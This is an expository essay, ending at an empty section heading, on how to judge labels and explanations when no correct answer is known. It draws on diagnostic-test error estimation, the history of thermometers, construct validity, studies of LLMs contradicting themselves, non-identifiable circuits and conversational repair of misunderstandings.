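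Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests without treating either as correct. Both tests are given to everyone in two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Let $\theta_g$ be the share of population $g$ that has the disease. Test $a$ has a false positive rate $\alpha_a$ (the share of healthy people it calls ill) and a false negative rate $\beta_a$ (the share of ill people it misses), and likewise for test $b$. The expected frequencies of three of the possible results are

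$$P_g(+,+) = \theta_g(1-\beta_a)(1-\beta_b) + (1-\theta_g)\,\alpha_a\alpha_b$$

$$P_g(+,-) = \theta_g(1-\beta_a)\beta_b + (1-\theta_g)\,\alpha_a(1-\alpha_b)$$

$$P_g(-,+) = \theta_g\beta_a(1-\beta_b) + (1-\theta_g)(1-\alpha_a)\alpha_b$$

In the first equation, two positive results come either from an ill person whom both tests detect or from a healthy person whom both misclassify. The frequency of two negatives is whatever remains, so it adds no information. One population therefore supplies three independent frequencies, too few to find five unknowns (four error rates and one prevalence). A second population supplies three more frequencies and adds only one unknown, its own prevalence, which brings the totals to six frequencies and six unknowns.

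In an invented example of the calculation, Ada and Ben go through two collections of 1,000 features and decide whether each feature responds to legal text.

| | Collection 1 | Collection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "legal" | 370 | 90 |
| Only Ada says "legal" | 130 | 90 |
| Only Ben says "legal" | 130 | 170 |
| Neither says "legal" | 370 | 650 |

They conflict on 260 features in each collection, so their average error rate is at least 13%. To get further, let $J = 1 - \alpha - \beta$, which measures how much more often an explainer says "legal" about legal features than about others. An explainer says "legal" about a share $\alpha + \theta_g J$ of a collection. Ada's share falls from 0.50 to 0.18 between the collections and Ben's from 0.50 to 0.26, so

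$$J_a(\theta_1-\theta_2) = 0.32 \qquad J_b(\theta_1-\theta_2) = 0.24$$

Multiplying these gives $J_aJ_b(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2 = 0.0768$.

If their mistakes are independent, the share on which both say "legal" exceeds the product of their separate shares by $\theta_g(1-\theta_g)J_aJ_b$. This excess is $0.37 - 0.50 \times 0.50 = 0.12$ in the first collection and $0.09 - 0.18 \times 0.26 = 0.0432$ in the second. The difference between the two excesses is also 0.0768, and it equals $J_aJ_b(\theta_1-\theta_2)(1-\theta_1-\theta_2)$. Equating this with the other expression for 0.0768, $J_aJ_b(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2$, gives $\theta_1-\theta_2 = 1-\theta_1-\theta_2$, so $\theta_1 = 0.5$. Then $J_aJ_b = 0.12/0.25 = 0.48$ and $(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2 = 0.0768/0.48 = 0.16$, so $\theta_2$ is either 0.1 or 0.9.

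With $\theta_2 = 0.1$, Ada is wrong about 10% of legal features and 10% of the others, and Ben is wrong about 20% of each. Substituting these values into the first equation gives $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.37$, as in the table. With $\theta_2 = 0.9$, both explainers are usually wrong, but they produce the same table. Hui and Walter rule out this second solution by assuming that the standard test is better than chance.

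They tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proved by growing the bacteria, the Mantoux had missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%. The estimates were close to these figures, although the patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data.

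### When the mistakes are not independent

The method works only if the disease is more common in one population than the other and each test is equally accurate in both. If the disease were equally common in both, the second population would only repeat the information in the first. Most importantly, the tests' errors must be independent once the patient's true condition is known. If a patient is ill, learning that one test missed the illness must not make it more likely that the other did.

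Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independence for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example, a pair of skin tests, doesn't clearly qualify, because both could miss someone whose skin reacts weakly. The comparison with the 362 proven cases is somewhat reassuring, because if the two tests had mostly missed the same people, the method would have estimated both miss rates well below their true values.

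Suppose Ada and Ben are two copies of one language model that always give the same answer, and each mislabels 20% of legal features and 20% of the others. Each copy labels about 500 features as legal in the first collection above and 260 in the second. The equations then fit perfectly with error rates of zero, and put the share of legal features in the second collection at 26% instead of 10%. No one could detect this mistake from the data, because finding the six unknowns uses all six frequencies and leaves none for checking the assumptions. Adding a third explainer who was always right would make the results worse, because the calculation would treat the copies' shared answers as the truth and count her as wrong whenever she disagreed with them.

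Agreement between two language models with similar training is stronger evidence than agreement between copies of one model, but weaker than agreement between independent tests. The two models were trained on much of the same text and may share habits, such as naming the topic of a passage and ignoring its style. If both label a feature from the same contracts, both are likely to label it "legal text" when it actually responds to long formal sentences. If we learn that one got this feature wrong, we should expect that the other did too. Agreement would be better evidence if the two methods had less in common, for example if one labelled the feature from passages and the other from how the model's writing changes when the feature is removed.

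Statisticians have since developed versions of the method that allow for dependent errors, but they still have to choose a form for the dependence. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, which concerns tests on food animals, warns that the estimates depend partly on the model chosen.

### Thermometers without a known temperature

Early users of thermometers had no correct readings to compare theirs with. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describes thermometers adjusted to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water. When the mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26, so at most one could be right. But checking which liquid expanded evenly with temperature required already knowing the temperature, which is a practical case of the problem of the criterion.

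In 1772 Jean-André De Luc had no known correct temperature to test thermometers against, so he tried to calculate one by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions. When the calculation gave 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol thermometer 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2, so he preferred mercury. But the calculated temperature depended on the assumption that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which John Dalton later disputed.

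Henri Victor Regnault's test, published in 1847, needed much less theory. He asked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. When his air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Two air thermometers with different air densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees. Regnault concluded that only air thermometers could be trusted at high temperatures.

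The test relies on a principle Chang calls "single value", that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. The disagreement bound rests on the same assumption about labels. Failing the test shows that something is wrong with an instrument, but passing it is weaker evidence that the instrument is accurate. If air does not expand evenly with temperature, two air thermometers can agree and both be wrong. NYU's slides on a later chapter note that Regnault never established that air expands evenly. If several types of thermometer had each passed his test but disagreed with the others, he could not have used it to choose between them.

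Agreement is stronger evidence when the instruments work in different ways. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much a piece of clay shrank. Rival methods included timing how long an object took to cool and measuring the expansion of air. Chang says that each rival was as poorly established as Wedgwood's method, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. That agreement was still some evidence that they were right, because the cooling and expansion methods would have to be off by the same amount to agree on a wrong temperature.

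Researchers could test feature labels as Regnault tested thermometers. They could give a labelling model two separate samples of passages on which the same feature is active. If the model produces the label "legal text" for one sample and "recipes" for the other, its labels are unreliable. If it produces "legal text" both times, the method has passed, but the label could still be wrong, since both samples may be full of contracts only because the whole collection is.

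According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Regnault's work did not end in a final proof. At some point people had to judge that the agreement was good enough to build on. Chang calls the wider process "epistemic iteration", which the HPS Podcast describes as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of the inquiry to correct it.

### Validation by a network of predictions

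Psychologists who measure anxiety or intelligence have no independent measure that they fully trust. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, also use the thermometer to explain how to proceed. People first valued the mercury column because it roughly matched what felt hot. Then they found that observers agreed well about its readings, and that a given material melted at nearly the same reading each time. Eventually physicists explained why heat makes mercury expand. By then nobody would reject a thermometer because it disagreed with someone's hand, even though touch had been the original standard.

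Cronbach and Meehl use "construct" for a quality, such as anxiety, that a test is supposed to measure but nobody observes directly. They say a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the set of laws connecting it with other qualities and with things people can observe. Researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking them.

In one example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate at 0.45 with how tense fraternity brothers think the student is, and at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking. The scores barely correlate with social class or career aims, whereas a measure of ambition probably would. Together these results favour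 anxiety, although none of them provides a known correct answer.

The same approach can sometimes put limits on how well a test measures something. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetical knowledge, then at least 16% of the variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity, and at most 84% reflects it. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with success on a practical puzzle that requires some creativity, a rough lower limit for the share that reflects creativity is 36%. This lower limit is tentative because the test and the puzzle may share something other than creativity.

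A network of predictions for the label "detects legal text" might include that the feature is active on French contracts, inactive on formally written recipes, and important when the model drafts a will. If three predictions this different came true, they would support the label better than finding the feature active on thirty English contracts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's virtue of scope rests on a similar idea.

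A failed prediction is harder to interpret than a successful one. The test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may be badly designed, and Cronbach and Meehl say the result alone does not show which. If the feature does not activate on French contracts, the label may be wrong, or the model may represent French law elsewhere. A researcher can reasonably revise either the label or the theory, but she must then test the revision on new data, because she can always find one that fits the data she already has.

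People also have to agree on the network. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean attacking people and another includes hidden hostility, they can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a test works. The researcher and colleague who understood "legal text" differently have the same problem, and writing out the predictions would reveal it. All this takes a lot of work, and Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists do it, leaving the validity of many popular measures unknown.

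### A model that contradicts itself

Two conflicting answers can also come from the same source. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) first asked why exams work for people, then used such conflicts to look for misunderstanding in language models.

An exam covers only a tiny part of what a student might be asked, yet teachers draw conclusions about the whole subject from it. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question reveals the mistake. In their notation, an interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that accepts or rejects each possible example, $f^*$ is the correct one, and $\mathcal{F}_h$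 is the set of interpretations people might have. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that

$$\text{if } f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

Only a person who has understood the concept gets every question in $S$ right. Writing a keystone requires a theory of error, because whoever writes it has to know which mistakes to rule out. A subtraction test, for example, needs 81 − 38 as well as 80 − 27, because two different bugs give the same wrong answer to 80 − 27. If language models misunderstand in ways that people never do, they may pass an exam written for people without understanding the concept. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have been built to impress visitors.

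In one experiment, the researchers still had an answer key. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to use the concept. Models failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example and 40% when asked to edit one. They misclassified about 28% of ready-made examples. The paper reports this as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that random guessing scores 1.

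The other experiments used no answer key. The researchers asked nine models for examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether what it had written was an example. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average (0.22 after doubling). The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering.

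The paper's more general procedure begins with questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. When a model answers one correctly, it writes and answers five more questions on the same concept, and also writes a subtly wrong version of each answer. The model then grades the answers without being told which were meant to be right. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked this answer wrong. Even a reader who doesn't know how cousins are numbered can tell that Claude made a mistake somewhere, because its grade contradicts its answer.

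Here the disagreement bound applies to a single model that both writes and grades the answers. If the model rejects an answer that it meant to be correct, either the answer or the grade is wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call their result a lower bound because the procedure misses any wrong answer that the model also grades as correct. Their overall figure of 0.62 is also doubled, and the models' grades actually differed from the expected grades about 31% of the time.

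A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, accepts that this is some evidence of a weakness but objects to the doubling, which it says makes the numbers look bigger. (Its corrected table also wrongly halves the writing and editing scores, which the paper had not doubled.) It also disputes the claim about people, since students can memorise a definition without being able to use it. This is a good objection, because the researchers gave examples of mistakes they thought people would not make but never gave people the tasks. Requiring several correct classifications as well as a definition would be a fairer keystone, and when the researchers tried this, the models' later performance improved only modestly.

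The reply also notes that the reasoning models rarely rejected their own examples but did no better at grading. The deliberately wrong answers may be part of the reason. If half the answers were flawed, a model that approved everything would be wrong about half the time, and doubling that error rate gives a score of 1. Gemini 2.0, which scored 0.86, may have often overlooked the errors it had just put in. That would be a real failure, but not clearly a misunderstanding of cousins or game theory. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so we can't infer from these rates how current ones would do.

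A single model's consistency is no more reassuring than agreement between two models. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will get 57 for 81 − 38 instead of 43, and will get 57 again each time he checks his answer using the same method.

### Rival explanations that all pass

The disagreement bound assumes that each question has one right answer. Méloux and colleagues studied XOR networks in which 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, which casts doubt on that assumption. They say such explanations are not "identifiable", a term from statistics for cases where the data are not enough to determine a single solution. For example, when two diagnostic tests are used in one population, infinitely many combinations of error rates can fit the same three frequencies.

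The researchers repeated the experiment with many small networks, adding a little random noise to the zeros and ones in the training data. No network had exactly one reading of its circuits as logic gates, and fewer than 2% had exactly one place where a candidate algorithm could be running. The median number of such places rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. These are undercounts, because for the larger networks the researchers skipped circuits that used most of the network, and when reading circuits they never considered gates spread over several neurons.

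The researchers concluded that poor training was unlikely to explain the whole problem. They had stopped training the networks when the error was small but not zero, so they tested the effect of varying the stopping point and the noise. Noise reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of readings.

If Ada and Ben each report one of these explanations, they may conflict at every step even though both pass every test. Counting their conflicts as errors assumes that the network uses one mechanism and not the other. If it does, at least one of them is wrong and the tests are too weak to show it. Otherwise, they may have made no mistake. Méloux and colleagues compare the second possibility to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

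A dispute they recount shows why the distinction matters. Makelov and colleagues warned that changing a model's activations can switch on normally dormant pathways, so a successful experiment may misrepresent how the model usually works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that explanations found this way can still be used to predict and control behaviour. Both can be right, because an explanation that is good enough for steering a model may still be wrong about how the model works when nobody interferes.

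For researchers who do want to know how the model works, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests based on a theory called causal abstraction. An explanation would have to account for every state of the network and give causal grounds for leaving any part out. Running a circuit on its own shows that its neurons are enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the full network relies on them. If Ada's circuit leaves out three neurons, she should also check how changing those three affects the full network.

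## How people in ordinary conversation find out that they were misunderstood

Ada has to think of a stricter test before she can discover that her circuit leaves something out. People in conversation get a test without planning one, because the other person's reply may not fit what the speaker meant. Conversation analysis, a branch of sociology that began in the 1960s, studies what people do with those replies. It uses recordings of ordinary talk, such as family dinners, phone calls and children's games. Transcribers write down the words and mark silences in tenths of a second, overlapping speech, and words that a speaker stretches or breaks off.

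### What a reply gives away

When someone asks "How are you?" and the listener answers "Fine", that one word shows a lot about how the listener understood the speaker, as Schegloff (1992) points out in *Repair after Next Turn*. The listener evidently thought the speaker had finished, heard a question, and knew that it called for a description rather than a yes or no. He also seems to have taken it as a routine greeting, since he didn't talk about his week. He shows all this just by answering, without trying to.

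To find out how a listener took a remark, an analyst looks at what the listener did next, and doesn't need her own theory of what the remark meant. In Schegloff's account, the people talking decide whether they have understood each other well enough for what they are doing, and the analyst reports their decision. If a speaker objects to a reply and then accepts a revised one, the analyst counts the first reply as a misunderstanding because the speaker treated it as one.

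Talbot Taylor and Deborah Cameron objected that interpreting each turn by looking at the next leads to an endless regress. The analyst uses the answer to interpret the question, but the answer also needs interpreting, as does the turn after it. Schegloff replied that a speaker who hears a misreading gets a chance to object almost at once. If she doesn't object, both the listener and the analyst have good reason to treat the reading as accepted. He conceded that the method isn't foolproof, because speakers sometimes notice a misreading and say nothing.

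### Repair by the speaker, and repair that the listener starts

In an invented example, Nora and Tom share a house with a blocked sink. Nora is expecting a plumber called Sam, and Tom has a niece called Sam. Nora asks Tom, "Is Sam coming on Tuesday?"

Nora may notice the ambiguity herself and fix it, which is called self-repair. She can break off and say "Is Sam, Sam the plumber, coming on Tuesday?", or finish the question and add "The plumber, I mean." *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) found that speakers start most self-repairs in the same turn as the trouble, and nearly always complete them before anyone else speaks.

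If Nora doesn't notice, Tom can start the repair. He can say "Huh?", which shows only that something went wrong, or "Who?", which shows that he caught everything except the person. He can also offer a reading for her to accept or reject, such as "You mean the plumber?" In each case, Nora then resolves the problem Tom pointed out.

Listeners tend to leave the correction to the speaker even when they know what it should be. In one of the recordings, a boy called Steven counts to ten in a game of water tag, and after six he says "eleven, eight, nine, ten". Susan waits until he has finished, then repeats the numbers as a question. He repeats the mistake. Nancy asks "Eleven?", and he says "Seven, eight, nine, ten". Both girls could have told him the right number. Schegloff and colleagues also found that listeners often wait slightly longer than usual before querying a remark, and that speakers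 often use the extra moment to correct themselves.

Anyone who can count would recognise Steven's mistake, but people also repair remarks that contain no mistake, and they let some mistakes pass. One speaker in the recordings begins to say that the bell rang and changes it to "the doorbell", although "bell" was correct. A saleswoman makes an obvious grammatical slip while praising some perfumes, and her customer just says "Uh huh". The researchers concluded that "nothing is, in principle, excludable" from the things people may repair, so they couldn't have listed in advance the remarks that would need it. BUGGY, by contrast, started with a catalogue of subtraction mistakes and searched pupils' answers for them.

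All these recordings were in English, and speakers of other languages might handle trouble differently. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, compared informal conversation in twelve languages from eight families, including Mandarin, Russian, Siwu (spoken in Ghana), Yélî Dnye (spoken in Island Melanesia) and Argentine Sign Language. They searched 48.5 hours of filmed talk among friends and families for every case in which a listener started a repair, and found 2,053, about one every 1.4 minutes. Every language had counterparts of "Huh?", "Who?" and "You mean the plumber?", and these three types made up 92% of the cases on average.

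The team also tested an older claim that listeners use the most specific form they can. "Huh?" takes the listener the least effort, averaging under four characters in the transcripts, while offering an interpretation averaged thirteen. If listeners only wanted to save themselves effort, they would always say "Huh?" The team estimated the probability of a "Huh?"-type repair at 39% in ordinary circumstances. It rose to 78% when there was noise during the unclear remark, and to 76% when people were talking over each other or the listener was busy with something else. It fell to 9% when the remark was an answer, which is easier to anticipate than a question. Listeners whose first attempt failed usually tried something more specific. The query and its answer together were on average about as long as the remark they repaired.

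The team did not know exactly what each listener had heard, so they had to infer from the circumstances which forms were possible. The 39% may include people who had caught most of a remark and said "Huh?" anyway. But the pattern held in all twelve languages, so it is unlikely to be a local habit of politeness.

A specific query also reveals more than a vague one. Schegloff and colleagues quote a conversation in which a woman mentions a cousin who teaches "there". The listener asks where, and she answers "Columbia". He asks "Columbia?" and she says "Uh huh". Then he asks "You mean Manhattan?", and she says no, she means a big university in a place called Columbia. If he had stopped at "Uh huh", he would have kept thinking she meant the university in New York. Her "Uh huh" confirmed that he had heard the word correctly, but she could correct his reading only after he said what it was.

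Most of the 2,053 cases, though, are non-understandings, in which the listener knew that something was wrong. Tom won't ask Nora who she means if he is wrongly sure that she means his niece.

### "No, I meant the plumber"

Suppose Tom answers, "No, she's got swimming." The plumber is a man, and Nora wouldn't expect to hear about his swimming, so she realises at once that Tom thought she meant his niece. "No," she says, "I don't mean your niece, I mean the plumber." Conversation analysts call this third-position repair. Nora's question is in first position, Tom's reply reveals his misunderstanding in second, and Nora corrects it in third. Tom can then answer the question she meant to ask.

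Schegloff gives a real case from a civil defence headquarters. Annie, the press officer, asks the chief engineer, Zebrach, which ones are closed and which are open. "Most of 'em," he says, and starts pointing. She tells him she means the roads, not the shelters. He says "Oh!" and, after eight seconds of silence, begins to list streets. His first answer was sensible and presumably accurate, and nobody who overheard it could have called it wrong without knowing that Annie meant the roads.

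In these corrections, the speaker usually begins with "no", then rejects the wrong reading ("I don't mean your niece") and supplies the right one ("I mean the plumber"). If the listener has just apologised or made an excuse, the speaker accepts that before rejecting the reading behind it. Speakers may leave out some of these steps, but they care about the order. Schegloff found several who began "I mean", broke off to put in a step they had skipped, and then started "I mean" again.

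The two most common kinds of misreading were picking the wrong person or thing, as Tom and Zebrach did, and mistaking what the speaker was doing. For example, Portia, who has several times failed to meet up with her sister Agnes, ends a phone call by saying that she'll probably see her one of these days. Agnes hears a complaint and begins to explain why she couldn't visit. "I know," Portia says, and adds that she isn't asking her to come. Analysts worked out these types afterwards from the corrections, but Portia could tell without them that she had been misunderstood, because she knew she hadn't been complaining.

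The correction need not come in the next turn. A fire dispatcher asks a caller for his house number, and the caller says that he has no phone. The dispatcher says "Sir?", the caller repeats that he has no phone at all, and the dispatcher only then explains that he means the house number. In a radio phone-in about juvenile crime, a caller says that suburban children rob for something to do. Well over a page of transcript later, the host mentions children who rob stores, and the caller explains that he had only meant vandalism and the like. In both cases, the correction comes after the other person has just said something that reveals how he took the earlier remark.

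Speakers also correct themselves after a reply that doesn't show how they were understood. Hannah says that someone is going to make his own paintings, her friend says "Mm hm", and Hannah changes "paintings" to "frames". In *Third Turn Repair*, Schegloff separates corrections like this from third-position repair. The distinction matters for studying misunderstanding because Hannah noticed her own slip, whereas Nora would not have noticed that she was misunderstood if Tom had only said "Mm hm".

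Sometimes the listener discovers the misunderstanding instead. If Nora asks when the plumber is coming and Tom thinks she means their niece, his answer, "No, Thursday", could fit either. Nora then asks how they are going to wash up until then. That would be an odd question about a niece, so Tom says, "Oh, you mean the plumber." Schegloff calls this fourth-position repair. In one of his examples, the director of civil defence telephones the manager of a truck yard, Phil, at home. The manager's son, also called Phil, picks up. The director says "Phil!" and the son says "Yeh". When the director gives his own name and asks whether there have been any requests for trucks, the son replies, "Oh you want my daddy."

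Schegloff calls the third and fourth positions in an exchange the last chance that conversation regularly provides for catching a misreading. The listener's reply gives the speaker evidence of how he took her remark, and her response to the reply gives him evidence that he took it wrongly. If neither of them notices, the misreading comes to light only if they happen to return to the subject. Schegloff found only a handful of fourth-position repairs, which he attributes to how few problems get that far. Ekberg's *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space* describes a rare case in which someone explained the trouble after the exchange was over, too late to prompt a new answer.

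Schegloff stresses that repair gives people a procedure and leaves open what the trouble might be, so they don't need to know beforehand what kinds of misunderstanding there are. If the colleague who read the label "detects legal text" had told the researcher that he would use the feature to catch people asking for legal advice, she could have said, "No, I meant contracts and statutes." That would have corrected his reading of the label, but the label itself could still be wrong.

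### A speaker who doesn't see the misreading

To make such a correction, the speaker has to know what she meant and work out how the listener took it, which she sometimes can't do. In another radio phone-in, a man whose driving licence has been suspended says he works in a driving school. The host assumes he is an instructor and wants to know how he manages without a licence. "What do you do at school?" he asks. The caller doesn't realise what the host has assumed, so he doesn't understand the question. He says "Excuse me?", and the host only repeats it. The caller then asks what the host means by "in school". The host reminds him that he works at a driving school, and the caller finally explains that he isn't an instructor yet. He couldn't correct the host's assumption earlier because he didn't know what it was, but he could say that he didn't understand the question.

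A worse failure occurs when the reply makes sense. During the Vietnam War, the host of a phone-in compared a possible American withdrawal with the end of the Korean War. He and his caller then talked about both countries, and both kept saying "there". The caller, meaning Korea, asked whether American troops weren't there because of the United Nations. The host thought he meant Vietnam and asked where he had got that "cockeyed idea". By the end they were almost shouting, and the host advised him to change newspapers. Later in the programme the caller rang back with a page reference from the 1968 *World Almanac*. The host broke in as he read it out, and they discovered that they had been talking about different countries, for which the host apologised.

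Each was right about the country he had in mind, but heard the other say something false. False statements are common enough in political arguments that neither suspected a misunderstanding. The host missed it because he was ready to believe that his caller was ignorant. A little of Davidson's charity would have helped, and he could have asked, "You mean in Vietnam?"

The transcripts also contain misreadings that speakers noticed but chose not to correct, which a count of phrases like "No, I meant" would miss. Betty, on the phone to her sister Ann, remarks that Ann's husband Bud can't have gone golfing. Ann thinks Betty is talking about her, and complains that she won't be allowed in a boat for a long time. Betty says "Awww," and then asks whether Bud wasn't playing golf, as if for the first time.

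Speakers can also think they were misunderstood when they weren't. A janitor asks a friend whether he has got his "thing" today, meaning his tax refund, and the friend says that he always keeps his thing with him. The janitor starts to correct him, but the friend laughs and says that he knew what the janitor meant. A count of corrections would include this one, even though the friend had understood.

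### Enough understanding to carry on

Betty may have kept quiet because the misreading did no harm and sympathy was more pressing. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan use the term "grounding" for the process in which people try to reach a shared belief that they have understood a remark well enough for their current purposes. They then move on. A nod, an "uh huh", a reply that fits, or the listener's continued attention is often enough.

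How much evidence speakers want that they were understood depends on what could go wrong. During the Apollo 11 mission, the astronauts and ground controllers repeatedly checked that the other had heard them. A couple discussing what to watch on television can be more casual. The medium also affects how soon the evidence arrives. Face to face, a speaker can see a puzzled look before she finishes her sentence, but an email may get no response until the reader has already acted on it.

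As people settle on a meaning, they also need fewer words for it. Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had pairs of people match a set of odd-looking figures over several rounds. In the first round, one speaker described a figure as someone ice skating, except with two arms sticking out in front. By the sixth round, the description was just "the ice skater". The short name worked because both partners remembered the longer description. Someone who joined in the sixth round would have found the name much less helpful and might have confidently picked the wrong figure.

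The label "detects legal text" may have begun the same way, as shorthand among people who had looked at the same contracts. It would be good enough for deciding which feature to examine next. The colleague needs a more exact understanding to build an alarm, but the people who agreed on the label didn't know anyone would use it for that.

### Explanations given in conversation

Much of this research concerns short remarks, whereas an explanation usually takes longer and involves one person who knows more than the other. Fisher's dissertation at Paderborn University, *Adaptive Explanations* (2025), starts from the view that the two people build an explanation together. The listener's questions and other responses help determine what the explainer covers and in how much detail.

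Fisher uses three sets of recordings. In the first, ECOLANG, listeners learn new words and then take a recall test, so she can compare their questions with what they remembered. The second set comes from three studies in which people explain a game. Listeners are actively engaged in the first study, trained to stay passive and give only neutral signals such as "mm hm" in the second, and trained to contribute substantially in the third. The last set comes from hospital consultations about operations on children, and shows who takes part at each stage of an explanation when a real decision depends on it.

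Observing an ordinary conversation may not show whether a talkative listener drew out a fuller explanation or a full explanation made the listener talkative. If researchers train listeners to behave in set ways, differences in how explainers talk are better evidence that they are responding to the listener. These differences don't show that explainers can tell whether the listener has understood. An explainer who hears only "mm hm" may slow down and repeat herself for a listener who followed everything, or carry on with one who has the rules backwards.

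Researchers need a separate measure of what the listener understood to test how well explainers judge a listener's understanding. The recall test provides one, because the experimenter knows which words the listener was supposed to learn, but it is narrow, since people can remember a word and be wrong about what it means. A link between questions and recall would also be hard to interpret, because listeners who ask more questions may learn more because they ask, or because they were more interested to begin with.

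An explanation can be misunderstood even when both people are paying attention. Berman (2026), in *What do you base that conclusion on?*, studied how doctors explain medical judgements and how lay people explain their judgements to each other in an experiment. He found that they often leave some of their premises unstated. A surgeon might say, "I wouldn't operate, because your pain is mild," and the patient has to supply the missing premise. The surgeon may mean that people with mild pain gain little from the operation, while the patient concludes that mild pain means there is nothing seriously wrong. If the patient just says "I see" and the surgeon moves on, the misunderstanding goes unnoticed.

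Berman also generated explanations of this kind from a simple type of statistical model whose reasoning can be read directly from its formula. Because the correct missing premise was therefore known, he could check that the model supported the conclusion a reader would draw from an explanation. In a workshop, orthopaedic surgeons found the explanations informative and could interpret them correctly. When a person gives the explanation, nobody can look up the missing premise, but the patient can ask for it.

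Written explanations often remove even that possibility. Berman describes an AI tool that the Swedish public employment service introduced in 2020 to help decide what support jobseekers should get. It listed ten factors that had influenced each recommendation, such as how long the person had been unemployed, but not how each factor had affected it. One caseworker said that it was sometimes impossible to understand what had been decisive. Caseworkers in that position knew that they hadn't understood, but someone who wrongly assumed that a long spell of unemployment had counted against a jobseeker, when it had counted in his favour, would have found nothing in the list to correct the mistake.

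A misunderstanding can also go unnoticed when a reply happens to fit both readings. Suppose Tom answers Nora's question with "Yes". He means that his niece is coming, but Nora thinks he means the plumber. Neither has any reason to say "Who?" or "No, I meant", so Nora doesn't find out until Tuesday, when the niece arrives instead of the plumber. An analyst with a perfect recording of the conversation would find a question followed by a suitable answer, with no repair to count. Misunderstandings like this are missing from collections of repairs, so we can't use those collections to estimate how common they are.

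## Experiments in which people misunderstand and do not notice

Nora and Tom can misunderstand each other until Tuesday because nothing in their conversation sounds wrong. To find out how often people miss such problems, researchers need conversations that they know contain one, and the simplest way to get them is to introduce the problems themselves. Because the researchers know what the problem is and the participants don't, they can compare what the participants understood with what the participants believe they understood.

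### Random answers that made sense

Garfinkel (1967), in *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, reports an experiment with ten undergraduates who thought they were helping to explore new forms of psychotherapy. Each student described a personal problem to a man he believed was a trainee counsellor, then asked him at least ten yes-or-no questions. The counsellor sat in another room and replied over an intercom. After each reply, the student unplugged the intercom and recorded his thoughts about the advice. The counsellor was an experimenter whose answers came from a table of random numbers.

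The students took the answers as advice. One Jewish student asked whether he should keep seeing a non-Jewish girl, and the answer was no. Later he asked whether to keep seeing her if his father allowed it but seemed unhappy, and the answer was yes. This surprised him, but he decided the counsellor probably didn't know what his father was like. When an answer was unclear, students often waited for later ones to clarify it. Some suspected a trick, but the suspicion tended to fade when the next answer seemed sensible.

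Garfinkel called this the "documentary method of interpretation". People treat what they observe as a sign of some underlying pattern, in this case the counsellor's view of their problem, and then use the pattern to interpret what they observe next. He thought sociologists do it too, since they often can't tell what they are looking at until they see what happens later. The method is fairly safe in ordinary conversation, because a speaker who is misunderstood can say "No, I meant the plumber." The students didn't have this protection, because the counsellor had no view of their problems and so never had a reason to correct them.

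Garfinkel's experiment was small. He described what the students said but did not count how often they were satisfied, and he had no comparison group that received real advice. "Yes" and "no" fit almost any question, and the students had good reason to trust a counsellor. The experiment shows that people can feel they have received a meaningful answer when nobody meant anything by it, but it does not show how easily this happens with longer answers or more suspicious listeners.

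### Crossed conversations

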